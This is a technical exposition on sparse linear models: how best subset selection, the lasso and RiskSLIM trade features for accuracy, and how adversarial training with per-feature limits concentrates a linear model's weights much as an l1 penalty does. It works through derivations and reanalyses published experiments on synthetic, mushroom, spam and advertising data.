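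| RiskSLIM and FasterRisk | Whole numbers only | Yes | No penalty on size, but a capped range | Usually minutes | Exact limit |

### How much accuracy short models lose

Best subset selection fits the training data at least as well as any other linear model with the same number of features, but it doesn't always predict best. Hastie and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data while varying the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance that the features can explain divided by the variance they can't. At a ratio of 1, even a perfect model explains half the variance in the outcome. At 0.25, which they thought more typical of noisy observational data, it explains a fifth.

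The lasso predicted better than best subset selection when the signal-to-noise ratio was low, because shrinkage keeps a model from fitting the noise, but worse when the ratio was high. The two methods predicted equally well at a ratio of about 1.2 in one set of simulations with 100 cases and ten features, and at about 0.4 with 500 cases and 100 features. With 1,000 features and at most 100 cases, best subset selection often did no better than the lasso at any ratio tested, although the Gurobi solver could run for only three minutes per model size and may not have found the best models. Forward stepwise selection did about as well as best subset selection throughout.

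In simulations with 100 features, only five of which had any real effect, the lasso models that predicted best used many more than five, because the lasso's shorter models shrank their coefficients too far. The relaxed lasso predicted as well as or better than the other methods in nearly all the simulations, and its models were about as short as those from best subset selection except at low signal-to-noise ratios. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) reports the same reversal between the lasso and best subset selection, and proposes adding shrinkage to the latter. The 2026 solvers also add shrinkage, through a ridge term in their objectives.

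Ustun and Rudin's work on predicting seizures in intensive care gives an idea of how much accuracy models can lose on real data when they use fewer features. They had 5,427 recordings of brain activity and 87 candidate features. A penalised logistic regression with 26 features reached an average AUC of 0.845 on test data. RiskSLIM scores reached 0.819 with six features, 0.816 with five and 0.801 with four. When they forced the penalised regression down to four features, its AUC fell to 0.742, even though its weights didn't have to be whole numbers. Most of that loss came from the way the regression was shortened, since the four-feature RiskSLIM score lost less than half as much. The small differences between the RiskSLIM scores are weaker evidence, because the AUC of the four-feature score ranged from 0.758 to 0.841 across the five test samples.

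On six public data sets, with a limit of five features, the gap between RiskSLIM and simple rounding varied greatly. For spam, the AUC was 0.928 with RiskSLIM and 0.620 with rounding, which left only one feature in the final model. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.843 with RiskSLIM and 0.832 with rounding. When the weights were scaled up to a maximum of 5 before rounding, rounding reached 0.846, slightly better than RiskSLIM.

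The AUC can also hide a serious fault, since it measures only how well a score ranks people. Ustun and Rudin tried replacing every weight with 1 or −1 in a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. The AUC was 0.698, almost the same as RiskSLIM's 0.699, but the predicted risks differed from the actual rates by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for RiskSLIM. Errors that large would badly mislead a judge who relied on the stated percentage, but not one who only compared defendants.

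Decision layers in neural networks can often lose most of their features with little loss of accuracy. Wong and colleagues shortened the decision layer of a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Cutting the features for each category from 2,048 to about 20 reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. Accuracy fell more on a task with ten types of scene, from 83.3% to 77.4%, but rose from 72.7% to 77.1% for a classifier of insulting comments. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layers whose accuracy on validation data was within 5% of the best, so keeping more features could have reduced the losses. The shortened ImageNet layer still has about 20,000 weights, because each category has its own set of features.

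## How adversarial training concentrates a linear model's weights

Adversarial training changes each training input, within a small limit, in the way that most increases the model's loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed inputs. It is usually used to protect models from people who tamper with inputs. If the limit applies to each feature separately, it also tends to shrink a linear model's weights on weak features towards zero, because the ℓ1 norm of the weights enters the loss, much as it does in the lasso. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) notes that earlier papers had not clearly stated that the resulting models are sparse.

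### The worst change to an input

We code the two outcomes as y = +1 and y = −1 and write w·x for the weighted sum of the features. We leave out the intercept because changing the features does not affect it. The loss for logistic regression is then log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). The quantity y w·x, called the margin, is positive when the model gives the correct outcome a probability above 0.5, and it grows as that probability rises.

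Let δᵢ be the change to feature i, which can be at most ε in either direction. Chalasani, Sadagopan and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Learning and Explainability in Structured Datasets*, derived the worst change as follows:

1. The loss falls as the margin rises, so the worst change makes the margin as small as possible.
2. The change adds Σ y wᵢδᵢ to the margin. Each term involves only one feature, so we can minimise the terms one at a time.
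3. The smallest possible value of y wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|, which we get by setting δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ).
4. Together these changes lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm. The loss becomes log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)).

For example, suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, a positive case has feature values of 1, 1 and 2, and ε is 0.1. The margin is 2. The worst change lowers the first and third features by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. This reduces the margin by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 and raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.176.

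The adversary shifts every feature that has a non-zero weight by the full ε, however small the weight is. A weight on a useless feature therefore increases the loss without improving the predictions, and training can lower the loss by setting that weight to zero.

Because ε is the same for every feature, units matter, as they do when we compare raw weights. In the New York apartment model, changing the number of bathrooms by an ε of 0.1 moves the predicted price by $35,000, while changing the floor area by the same ε moves it by only $100. Analysts should therefore standardise the features before adversarial training, as they do for the lasso.

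When the outcome is a quantity such as a price, changes within the limit can shift the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction. The worst shift moves the prediction away from the actual outcome by this full amount, so the worst-case squared loss is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)². Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that for any convex loss, the worst case is one of these two extreme shifts.

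If the limit instead applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σδᵢ²), the worst change is −yεw/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The logistic loss becomes log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₂)). With weights of 2 and 0.01, reducing the smaller one lowers the ℓ2 norm at a rate of only 0.005, compared with 1 for the ℓ1 norm. Like the ridge penalty, the ℓ2 norm therefore doesn't favor exact zeros. However, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a large enough ε makes all the weights exactly zero at once, which ridge regression never does.

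### A pull that depends on the model's errors

The lasso pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same strength, λ, however well the model fits. To find the corresponding pull in adversarial training, we differentiate the logistic loss by the weight wᵢ, which gives

−p × (y xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ))

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong outcome on the changed input. Training moves the weight in the opposite direction to this derivative, so each case pulls a non-zero weight towards zero with strength pε. If ε is 0.1, the pull is 0.098 for a case with a margin of −4 after the change, 0.05 for a margin of 0, and only 0.0018 for a margin of 4, where the model is confidently right.

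The factor p also multiplies y xᵢ, the part of the derivative that fits the weight to the data. As the lasso's fit improves, this part shrinks while the penalty stays at λ, so the weights stop growing. In adversarial training, the penalty shrinks along with this part, so on some data the weights keep growing.

In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) studied data that a linear model can classify perfectly even after the worst changes. Scaling up all the weights then always reduces the loss, so the weights grow forever. They proved that the weights' proportions still converge, whatever fixed step size the training uses. In one of their examples, ε is 0.25 and the two positive cases have feature values (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). Ordinary training would approach weights in the ratio 2 to 1. The worst change reduces the second feature of the first case to zero,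 so a positive weight on that feature no longer helps there. Adversarial training therefore approaches a model that relies on the first feature alone.

Adversarial training concentrates the weights very slowly. The ratio of the second weight to the first falls roughly as log(log t)/log t after t steps, and is still about 0.19 after a million steps. Feng and Paudice also proved that no speed can be guaranteed for all data sets. For any ε and any number of steps, there is a data set on which the loss is still above its lowest value by an amount that depends only on ε. A model's weights may therefore be less concentrated than the theory predicts simply because training stopped.

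### Which weights shrink and which grow

To find out which features keep their weight, Chalasani and colleagues analysed synthetic data in which the outcome y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature i equals y with probability 0.5 + bᵢ and −y otherwise, where bᵢ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Its correlation with y is therefore 2bᵢ. Given y, the features are independent of one another.

Their Theorem 3.1 gives bounds on how much a weight changes on average in one training step. The upper bound for a positive weight, with a learning rate of 1, follows from the derivative above:

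1. With probability 0.5 + bᵢ the feature agrees with the outcome, and the weight changes by p(1 − ε).
2. With probability 0.5 − bᵢ it disagrees, and the weight changes by −p(1 + ε).
3. Let p₊ be the average of p over the cases where the feature agrees. When a feature with a positive weight disagrees, it makes the model's prediction worse. The coins are independent, so the other features don't make up for this, and the average of p is higher than p₊.
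4. The average change is therefore at most p₊ × [(0.5 + bᵢ)(1 − ε) − (0.5 − bᵢ)(1 + ε)], which simplifies to p₊ × (2bᵢ − ε).

If ε exceeds the label-correlation, this bound is negative and the weight shrinks on average. The theorem's lower bound is p₊ × (2bᵢ − wᵢ − ε(1 + wᵢ)). If ε is less than (2bᵢ − wᵢ)/(1 + wᵢ), the lower bound is positive and the weight is guaranteed to grow on average. When ε lies between this value and the label-correlation, the theorem doesn't determine whether the weight grows or shrinks on average. A weight with the wrong sign shrinks on average for any ε, and the guaranteed shrinkage increases with ε. A weight of zero moves in the correct direction on average, even for a very weak feature.

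Chalasani and colleagues give an example with two features and an ε of 0.1. The first feature has a bias of 0.2, so it agrees with the outcome 70% of the time and has a label-correlation of 0.4. The second has a bias of 0.001, so it agrees 50.1% of the time and has a label-correlation of 0.002. A positive weight on the second feature shrinks by at least 0.098p₊ on average. A weight of 0.05 on the first feature is guaranteed to grow for any ε below 0.35/1.05 = 0.33, so at 0.1 it grows by between 0.245p₊ and 0.3p₊.

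The first weight is guaranteed to grow only until it reaches about 0.27, but the value that minimises the average loss is higher. Solving for the minimum directly gives weights of about 0.67 and 0, compared with 0.85 and 0.004 in ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore removes the weak feature and reduces the strong feature's weight by about a fifth.

The theorem describes the average effect of single training steps, not the final model. It also assumes that features are independent of each other once the label is known, which is rare in real data. Chalasani and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't cover accuracy, but they suggest that training might preserve it if there is a gap between how strongly the useful and useless features correlate with the label. An ε inside that gap, or somewhat below its upper end, should then remove the useless features and keep the rest.

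### When every weight goes to zero

If ε is larger than every label-correlation, the best model on the coin data gives every feature zero weight. This derivation is new and does not come from Chalasani and colleagues. It uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average.

1. The logistic loss is a convex function of the margin. The average loss is therefore at least log(1 + exp(−M)), where M is the average margin after the worst changes.
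2. The average of y xᵢ is 2bᵢ, so M = Σ(2bᵢwᵢ − ε|wᵢ|), which is at most Σ(2|bᵢ| − ε)|wᵢ|.
3. If ε exceeds every 2|bᵢ|, M is negative unless all the weights are zero, so any other model has an average loss above log 2.
4. The all-zero model has a loss of exactly log 2, or about 0.693, in every case. It is therefore the only minimiser.

The argument still holds if the model has an intercept, as long as the two outcomes are equally common, because the intercept raises the margin for one outcome by as much as it lowers it for the other. The features don't need to be independent or two-valued either, because on any balanced data set we can replace 2bᵢ with the average of y xᵢ, which for a standardised feature is its correlation with the label. The threshold is exact, because if this average is larger than ε in absolute value for some feature, giving that feature a small weight with the correct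 sign lowers the loss.

For the squared loss, Ribeiro and colleagues similarly proved that all the weights are zero if and only if ε is at least the largest value across features of |Σ xᵢy| / Σ|y|, where the sums run over the cases. When y is always +1 or −1, this threshold is the same as for logistic regression.

We can use a similar argument to find which features the best model keeps on the coin data at a smaller ε. Take the best model that leaves out feature i. Its errors are unrelated to xᵢ once we know the outcome, so adding a small weight with the correct sign changes the average loss at a rate of (ε − 2|bᵢ|) times the average of p. If ε is at least the label-correlation, 2|bᵢ|, the small weight doesn't reduce the loss, and neither does a larger one, because the loss is convex. The best model therefore keeps exactly the features whose label-correlation exceeds ε.

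This rule fails when features depend on each other. Label-correlation measures each feature on its own, so it can miss a feature that is useful only in combination with another. Suppose one feature is the outcome plus a random error of +1 or −1, and a second feature is the error alone. The second feature's label-correlation is zero, but subtracting it from the first gives the outcome exactly. For any ε below 0.5, adversarial training keeps both features.

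Training doesn't always reach the minimum either. In a simulation by Chalasani and colleagues with ε = 1, the useful features had correlations of about 0.4 with the label, so the best weights were close to zero, but those features kept a small total weight of 0.205. One likely reason is that a weight that reaches zero tends to move away again at the next step.

### When adversarial training matches the lasso

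Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robust Regression and Lasso* that the lasso itself protects against a worst-case change, but with a different limit. In a data table with a row for each case and a column for each feature, each column can change by up to c, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If r = y − w·x is the error for a case, the worst-case value of √(Σr²) is exactly its value on the unchanged data plus c‖w‖₁. Minimising this sum is called the square-root lasso, which gives the same models as the lasso but at different penalty strengths.

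Adversarial training limits the changes in each row instead. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, expand its squared loss into

mean of r² + 2ε‖w‖₁ × (mean of |r|) + ε²‖w‖₁²

In the lasso, the number that multiplies ‖w‖₁ is fixed, but here it includes the average absolute error, which changes with the weights. Suppose that at the solution the signs of the errors are unrelated to the features, so that sign(r) × xᵢ adds up to zero over the cases for every feature. Setting the derivatives of this expression to zero then shows that the solution is exactly a lasso solution, with λ equal to ε × (mean of |r| + ε‖w‖₁) when the lasso's loss is half the mean squared error.

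Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which a linear model's average absolute error does not depend on its weights. The outcomes must not be negative, every feature must average zero, and the model must have no intercept. In addition, ‖w‖₁ must be no larger than the smallest ratio, over all cases, of the outcome to the largest absolute feature value. Under these conditions, no prediction is higher than the actual outcome, and the average absolute error equals the average outcome.

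These conditions are restrictive, since a regression with an intercept normally has errors in both directions. When they don't hold, the match is not exact, but Ribeiro and colleagues show that the solutions are approximately the same if the features are symmetrically distributed around zero. They also compared the two methods on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients and ten features, and the regularisation paths were almost indistinguishable.

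The match is exact without such conditions if the regression uses absolute errors instead of squared ones. The worst-case loss for each case is then |r| + ε‖w‖₁, so the penalty is separate from the error. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) includes this result and a similar one for regression that minimises the largest error. In logistic regression, the penalty stays inside the loss. Xie and Huo (2024) show in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* that for small ε the average loss rises by about ε‖w‖₁ times the average probability that the model gives to the wrong outcome.

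| Limit on the changes | Error or loss | What training minimises | Relation to the lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change in each column | Root of summed squares | √(Σr²) + c‖w‖₁ | Same models at a different λ |
| ε for each feature in each case | Squared | Mean of (\|r\| + ε‖w‖₁)² | Exact only under conditions such as Ribeiro and colleagues' |
| ε for each feature in each case | Absolute | Mean of \|r\| + ε‖w‖₁ | Exactly an ℓ1 penalty, but on absolute errors |
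| ε for each feature in each case | Logistic | Mean of log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)) | Similar for small ε, with a pull that depends on the errors |
| Euclidean length of the change in each case | Squared | Mean of (\|r\| + ε‖w‖₂)² | Closer to ridge regression |

Adversarial training and the square-root lasso are the two extremes of one family of methods. In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) fix a total budget for changes to the training cases and vary how unevenly it can be divided among them. Giving every case the same limit produces adversarial training, while letting the worst-case changes grow in proportion to each case's error produces the square-root lasso. Stefansson and colleagues prove that the methods in between share several properties of the two extremes, including setting every weight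 to zero when the budget is large.

Adversarial training differs most from the lasso when ε is small and there are more features than cases. Many models then fit the training data perfectly. The lasso approaches the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm only as λ goes to zero, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training reaches it at every ε below a threshold. For example, with a single case where x = 1 and y = 1, the adversarial loss is (|1 − w| + ε|w|)², so the best weight is 1 for any ε below 1 and drops to 0 above it. The lasso weight is 1 − λ, which falls gradually as λ grows. With many features and few cases, a small ε can therefore leave a model that fits all the noise in its training data.

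### Choosing ε

Even a useless feature usually correlates somewhat with the outcome in a finite sample. Chalasani and colleagues note that this chance correlation is typically around 1/√n for n cases, or about 0.03 for 1,000 cases. An ε much smaller than this will not remove such features.

In their paper on asymptotic behavior, Xie and Huo found that the same rate matters as the sample size n grows. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the weights of irrelevant features have a positive probability of being exactly zero. If ε shrinks faster, adversarial training ends up behaving like ordinary training. If it shrinks more slowly, the weights converge more slowly and bias dominates their error. They also proved that limiting the Euclidean length of the change never gives a positive probability of exact zeros.

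Although adversarial training can set some weights to zero, Xie and Huo proved that it still has some probability of choosing the wrong set of features, however large the sample gets. To fix this, they first train an ordinary model, then train adversarially while limiting the change in each feature to ε divided by the absolute value of its ordinary weight. A feature with an ordinary weight of 0.01 can change 100 times as much as one with a weight of 1, so weak features face a much heavier penalty. The probability that this method selects exactly the right features approaches 1 as the sample grows.

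In a test on simulated data, three of the ten features had a real effect. With 1,000 cases, the distance between the estimated and true weights was 0.050 for the standard method with ε = 1/√n and 0.025 for the two-step method. But with 100 cases, the distance was 0.090 for adversarial training with a much smaller ε of 0.01 and 0.161 for the two-step method. The two-step method's advantage thus depends on having enough data.

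The more features there are, the more likely it is that a useless one will correlate with the outcome by chance. For data with n cases and p features, where n is less than p, Xie and Huo's paper on high-dimensional regression sets ε in proportion to √(log p / n). If only s features have a real effect and the correlations between features stay within certain limits, the average squared prediction error is of order s log p / n. The lasso achieves the same rate, and no method can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor. The paper also studies limits on the total change within a group of features, such as the columns for one categorical feature. This version can predict better when the relevant features are concentrated in a few groups.

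Adversarial training has one practical advantage over the lasso. A good λ depends on how noisy the outcomes are, which analysts rarely know. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that a good ε doesn't depend on the noise, because the average error already multiplies the penalty, so doubling the noise doubles the penalty's strength. The square-root lasso has the same advantage.

This makes it possible to choose a default ε without trying many values. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) repeatedly replace the outcomes with random noise and calculate the smallest ε that would make every weight zero. Their default is the ε large enough to do this for 95% of the random outcomes. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, a model with this default explained 35% of the variance in a trait, compared with 38% for a lasso with λ tuned by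 cross-validation. The ranges of the two results overlapped widely.

### Computing the weights

Adversarial training of a linear model doesn't require a search for the worst change, as it does for most neural networks, because a simple formula gives that change. The ℓ1 norm still makes training difficult because it gives the loss a corner wherever a weight is zero. Ordinary gradient steps can jump back and forth across the corner and leave weights small but not exactly zero. The guaranteed error after k steps falls only as 1/√k, so reducing it to a hundredth takes 10,000 times as many steps.

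For logistic regression, Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the corner by replacing the norm with an extra variable. After each gradient step, they move to the nearest point where this variable is at least ε‖w‖₁. If the step violates this constraint, the correction soft-thresholds the weights, which can set some exactly to zero. The guaranteed error after k steps falls as 1/k, or as 1/k² in a faster version.

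For linear regression, adversarial training can be done by solving a series of ridge regressions in which each feature has its own penalty. After each round, features with small weights get larger penalties, which push those weights further towards zero. On the wheat data this took less than five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not finished after a day. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the same method to find sparse combinations of features that summarise a data set.

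Neural networks usually have no such formula, but part of the theory still applies. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that adversarial training with a small limit on the change to each feature acts like a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the network's gradient, averaged over the data. A linear model's gradient is its weights, which are the same for every input, but a network's gradient varies between inputs, so the penalty can leave different features with influence in different cases.

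## Measured effects of adversarial training on weights and accuracy

In experiments, adversarial training concentrates the weights of linear models, usually with little change in AUC. Most of the evidence comes from Chalasani and colleagues, who trained logistic regressions on synthetic data, two public data sets and records from nine advertising campaigns. The later version of their paper, published in 2020, adds neural networks that classify images. It is harder to determine why useful weights remained at the very large values of ε used in some tests, and whether an ordinary ℓ1 penalty would have worked as well.

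### Eight useful features and eight random ones

Chalasani and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one trained adversarially at ε = 1.0. Their synthetic data had 1,000 cases, 700 of them for training, and 16 features with values of +1 or −1. Eight identical features agreed with the outcome about 70% of the time, which gave them a label-correlation of 0.4. The other eight were random.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
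|---|---|---|
| Total weight of the predictive features | 0.724 | 0.205 |
| Total weight of the random features | 0.661 | 0.001 |
| AUC | 0.668 | 0.676 |

The ordinary model put 48% of its weight on features unrelated to the outcome, because random features correlate slightly with the outcome in a sample of 700 cases. Adversarial training cut that share to 0.5%. The gain in AUC is too small to be meaningful with only 300 test cases. AUC also had little room to improve, since a feature that is right 70% of the time has an AUC of 0.70 and seven copies of it add no information.

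The total weight of 0.205 is surprising because ε exceeds every feature's correlation with the label here, so the adversarial loss is lowest when all weights are zero. If we ignore the random features, a total weight of 0.205 gives an average adversarial loss of about 0.76, compared with 0.69 with all weights at zero. Removing the weight would lower the loss, so it must remain because of how the optimiser worked.

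Exactly what kept it there is unclear. The tendency of weights to move away from zero again can't be the whole reason, because it should affect the random features about as much, and their average weight was about 0.0001, compared with 0.026 for the predictive features. Using identical features doesn't explain it either. They violate the independence assumption in the original theorem about weight updates, but the later version covers groups of related features and also predicts that these eight weights will shrink as a group.

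The AUC measures only ranking, so it cannot reveal such a problem. If all the useful weights shrink by the same factor, the predicted probabilities change, but the AUC stays the same until the weights reach zero, when it drops to 0.5. Suppose the outcome predicted by the features is correct 70% of the time. Without an intercept, a total weight of 0.205 gives that outcome a probability of 55%, while the ordinary model's total weight of 0.724 gives it 67%.

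A smaller ε should work better on these data. With 700 cases, chance correlations are around 0.04, so an ε of 0.2 would be enough to remove the random features. The adversarial loss would then be lowest at a total weight of about 0.46, which gives a probability of 61%.

### Mushrooms and spam

One of the public data sets describes 8,142 mushrooms by 22 categorical features, and the model predicts whether each is edible. The other, Spambase, describes 4,601 emails by 57 numerical features, and the model predicts which are spam. Chalasani and colleagues looked for the most concentrated model whose AUC was within 0.01 of the ordinary model's. They counted a weight as significant if it was at least 1% as large as the largest weight.

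| | Mushrooms | Spambase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: AUC | 1.00 | 0.974 |
| Ordinary training: significant weights | 97% | 96% |
| Adversarial training: ε | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial training: AUC | 0.99 | 0.964 |
| Adversarial training: significant weights | 12% | 53% |
| ℓ1 penalty: λ | 600 | 200 |
| ℓ1 penalty: significant weights | 18% | 80% |

The mushroom model went from about 116 significant columns to 14. The number of original features with a significant impact on its predictions fell from about 20 to 8. The spam model went from 55 significant weights to about 30, which is still a long list.

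The mushroom result has the same problem as the synthetic one. Each column contains a 0 or a 1, so an ε of 1.6 is larger than the whole range. A column with a positive weight counts as evidence that a mushroom is edible. The worst change lowers its value to at most −0.6 for every edible mushroom and raises it to at least 1.6 for every poisonous one, so the feature always favors the wrong class. The same happens with negative weights, and with any ε above 0.5, so the best model again has no weights. The AUC of 0.99 comes from weights that training had not removed.

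For Spambase, where the features were standardised, the model that minimises the adversarial training loss at an ε of 0.6 would also use no features, unless some feature had a correlation of about 0.6 or more with the label. That would be very high for the frequency of a single word.

Chalasani and colleagues acknowledge that changing every column at once produces an input that doesn't describe any possible mushroom. They suggest that limiting the adversary to valid inputs might give even better concentration. In the later version of the paper, they used an ε of 0.1 for both data sets.

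### Nine advertising campaigns

The advertising data came from MediaMath, a company that was training around 40,000 models at a time to predict how people respond to ads. Most of the features were categorical, so one-hot encoding produced a very large number of columns. The last column of the table below is the total impact of all features divided by the largest impact of any single feature.

| Campaign | ε | AUC, ordinary → adversarial | Significant weights | Feature impact ratio |
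|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 | 0.01 | 0.560 → 0.556 | 12.93% → 0.39% | 5.80 → 2.87 |
| 622 | 0.01 | 0.565 → 0.561 | 27.11% → 4.21% | 5.73 → 3.55 |
| 645 | 0.01 | 0.573 → 0.627 | 16.26% → 1.07% | 31.78 → 10.60 |
| 735 | 0.01 | 0.758 → 0.765 | 12.20% → 0.51% | 21.82 → 16.36 |
| 479 | 0.001 | 0.697 → 0.694 | 11.23% → 6.17% | 12.52 → 12.34 |
| 594 | 0.001 | 0.702 → 0.702 | 16.91% → 1.09% | 12.54 → 11.19 |
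| 473 | 0.001 | 0.683 → 0.673 | 28.02% → 3.58% | 14.69 → 15.69 |
| 070 | 0.001 | 0.622 → 0.625 | 18.53% → 7.55% | 26.21 → 24.00 |
| 733 | 0.001 | 0.658 → 0.667 | 27.35% → 9.91% | 11.36 → 11.60 |

The share of significant weights fell in every campaign, by a factor of 1.8 to 33. Chalasani and colleagues examine campaign 735 most closely, and its results are among the best. Its share fell by a factor of 24, while its AUC rose slightly.

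The AUC rose in four campaigns, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The largest loss was 0.010, in campaign 473. Campaign 645 gained 0.054, probably because its ordinary model had fitted a lot of noise. Across the other eight campaigns, the average change was almost zero. These figures may slightly overstate how well adversarial training preserves the AUC, because they come from the same validation data the researchers used to look for an ε that preserved it. Some of the models also had little accuracy to lose. In campaign 285, the ordinary model ranked cases only a little better than chance, so discarding nearly all its weights barely affected the AUC.

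The results are weaker at the level of whole features. At an ε of 0.01, the impact ratio fell by 25% to 67%. At 0.001, it changed by no more than 11%, and it rose in campaigns 473 and 733. The share of features with a significant impact also rose slightly in campaign 733. Adversarial training removed many values of categorical features, which might be particular websites or cities, without removing the features themselves. Even in campaign 735, influence was spread as widely as it would be over 16 equally important features.

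Storage depends on the number of weights, and Chalasani and colleagues point out that a company with tens of thousands of models could save a lot of space with fewer weights. Someone trying to work out what drives the predictions would care more about the number of features.

### The range of ε that preserves accuracy

Chalasani and colleagues describe a "goldilocks zone" of ε values large enough to remove weak features but small enough to keep the AUC within 0.01 of the ordinary model's. The zone ran from about 1.25 to 1.6 for mushrooms, from 0.4 to 0.6 for Spambase, and from 0.01 to 0.03 for campaign 735. They argue that a suitable ε is easy to find because a range of values works.

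That is true once the search is close to the right range. The top of each range is only 1.3 to 3 times the bottom, but the ranges differ by a factor of more than 100 from one data set to another. An ε that works for the mushroom data would be useless for the advertising data. The bottom of the range depends on how much concentration the analyst wants, and the top depends on the limit on AUC.

### Whether an ℓ1 penalty could do the same

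In the first version of the paper, Chalasani and colleagues concluded that ℓ1 penalties do not easily reproduce these results. They reported that the synthetic test needed an unusually large λ, and that no λ matched adversarial training on the public data sets or the advertising data. In campaign 735, a λ of 0.2 left 5% of the weights significant, compared with 0.5% for adversarial training. Larger penalties reduced the AUC considerably but never brought the share below 2.5%.

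The claim about an unusually large λ rests on a misleading comparison of units. The researchers used an optimiser called FTRL, short for "follow the regularized leader". McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, describe the version that Google used to predict clicks on search ads. For each feature, the optimiser keeps a running total, z, of the gradients from all the training steps so far, with a correction for earlier weights and changes in the learning rate. The weight is then

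- 0 if |z| is at most λ
- −η × (z − λ·sign(z)) otherwise, where η is the learning rate

This is soft thresholding, as in the lasso, but it compares a fixed λ with a sum over all the steps, which can grow with every step. Two widely used machine-learning libraries give the same rule, TensorFlow in the code of *ftrl.py* (2015) and Keras in its documentation.

The synthetic test took 7,000 steps, from 200 passes through 700 cases in batches of 20. A λ of 200 spread over 7,000 steps is only about 0.029 per step. We can estimate what it would do if each step uses the average gradient of its batch:

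1. When all the weights are zero, a feature's average gradient is half its label-correlation. That is about 0.2 for the predictive features and 0.019 for a typical random one.
2. The predictive features' totals reach 200 after about 1,000 steps, and their weights then start to grow.
3. A typical random feature's total is only about 130 after 7,000 steps, so its weight is still zero when training ends.

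A λ in the hundreds is therefore about what these data require. Adversarial training pulled weights towards zero much more strongly. At ε = 1.0, the pull on a weight was about 0.5 per step, or roughly 3,500 over the whole run.

A reader could easily mistake the units of λ, because an earlier paper on the same algorithm defined the penalty differently. *A Unified View of Regularized Dual Averaging and Mirror Descent* (McMahan, 2010) sets the penalty after t steps to tλ, so λ is the strength per step. Under that definition, a λ of 600 would have set every weight in the mushroom model to zero, because the model's columns contain only zeros and ones and no gradient can be larger than 1. Since 18% of the weights were still significant, the software must have applied λ as a fixed total.

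McMahan also explains that a fixed total penalty makes sense when an analyst has a prior belief about how large the weights are likely to be, because that belief shouldn't get stronger with each new case. A fixed penalty represents this correctly when training makes a single pass through the data. But 200 passes count every case 200 times and the penalty only once, so the penalty gets weaker as training continues. In the synthetic example, a typical random feature would enter the model after about 10,600 steps. Two analysts who chose the same λ could therefore end up with models with different numbers of features just because one trained for longer.

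When Chalasani and colleagues increased λ until the AUC fell, the ℓ1 models were still less concentrated than the adversarially trained ones. Part of the reason may be that the ℓ1 penalty also shrinks strong weights, which can reduce accuracy before all the weak features are removed. The measure may also have favored adversarial training, because it counts a weight as significant only if it is at least 1% of the largest, and adversarial training left many smaller weights that weren't zero. Adding a small ℓ1 penalty (λ = 0.01) set those weights to zero, and the researchers describe the two methods as complementary.

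The choice of optimiser alone can also change the number of non-zero weights. McMahan and colleagues report that FOBOS, another algorithm for training with an ℓ1 penalty, produced 38% more non-zero weights than FTRL at the same accuracy. McMahan attributed the difference to FTRL solving for the penalty's effect exactly, while FOBOS replaces the penalties from earlier steps with approximations based on their slopes. In adversarial training, the ℓ1 norm is inside the loss, so FTRL handles it through gradients and loses its usual advantage.

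A fair comparison would train both methods until their objectives stop improving, or tune the learning rate and number of steps separately for each. It would try wide ranges of λ and ε, with λ expressed per case, and choose their values on data not used to report accuracy. It would also include the relaxed lasso, which undoes some of the shrinkage, and count exact zeros as well as significant weights. Several random splits of the data would show whether a difference such as 12% against 18% is larger than chance would produce. Chalasani and colleagues accept that careful tuning of ordinary training might reproduce their results on particular data sets, and say that the advantage of adversarial training is its simplicity.

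They make a similar argument against an even simpler method, discarding features with a low label correlation before training. This should remove much the same features, but the analyst has to prepare the data again for every new cutoff, and may also have to re-encode a categorical feature to drop single values of it. These are reasonable objections to a correlation filter, but they don't apply to the lasso, which also needs only one number and can remove individual columns.

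### The later tests, with neural networks

For the 2020 version, Chalasani and colleagues replaced FTRL with the Adam optimiser. Adam has no built-in ℓ1 rule, so the penalty has to be part of the loss at every step. They also changed the measure to the average Gini index of attributions calculated with integrated gradients. The table gives the increase in that index over an ordinary model and the loss in accuracy.

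| Data set | Model | Adversarial: Gini increase | Adversarial: accuracy lost | ℓ1: Gini increase | ℓ1: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Neural network | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
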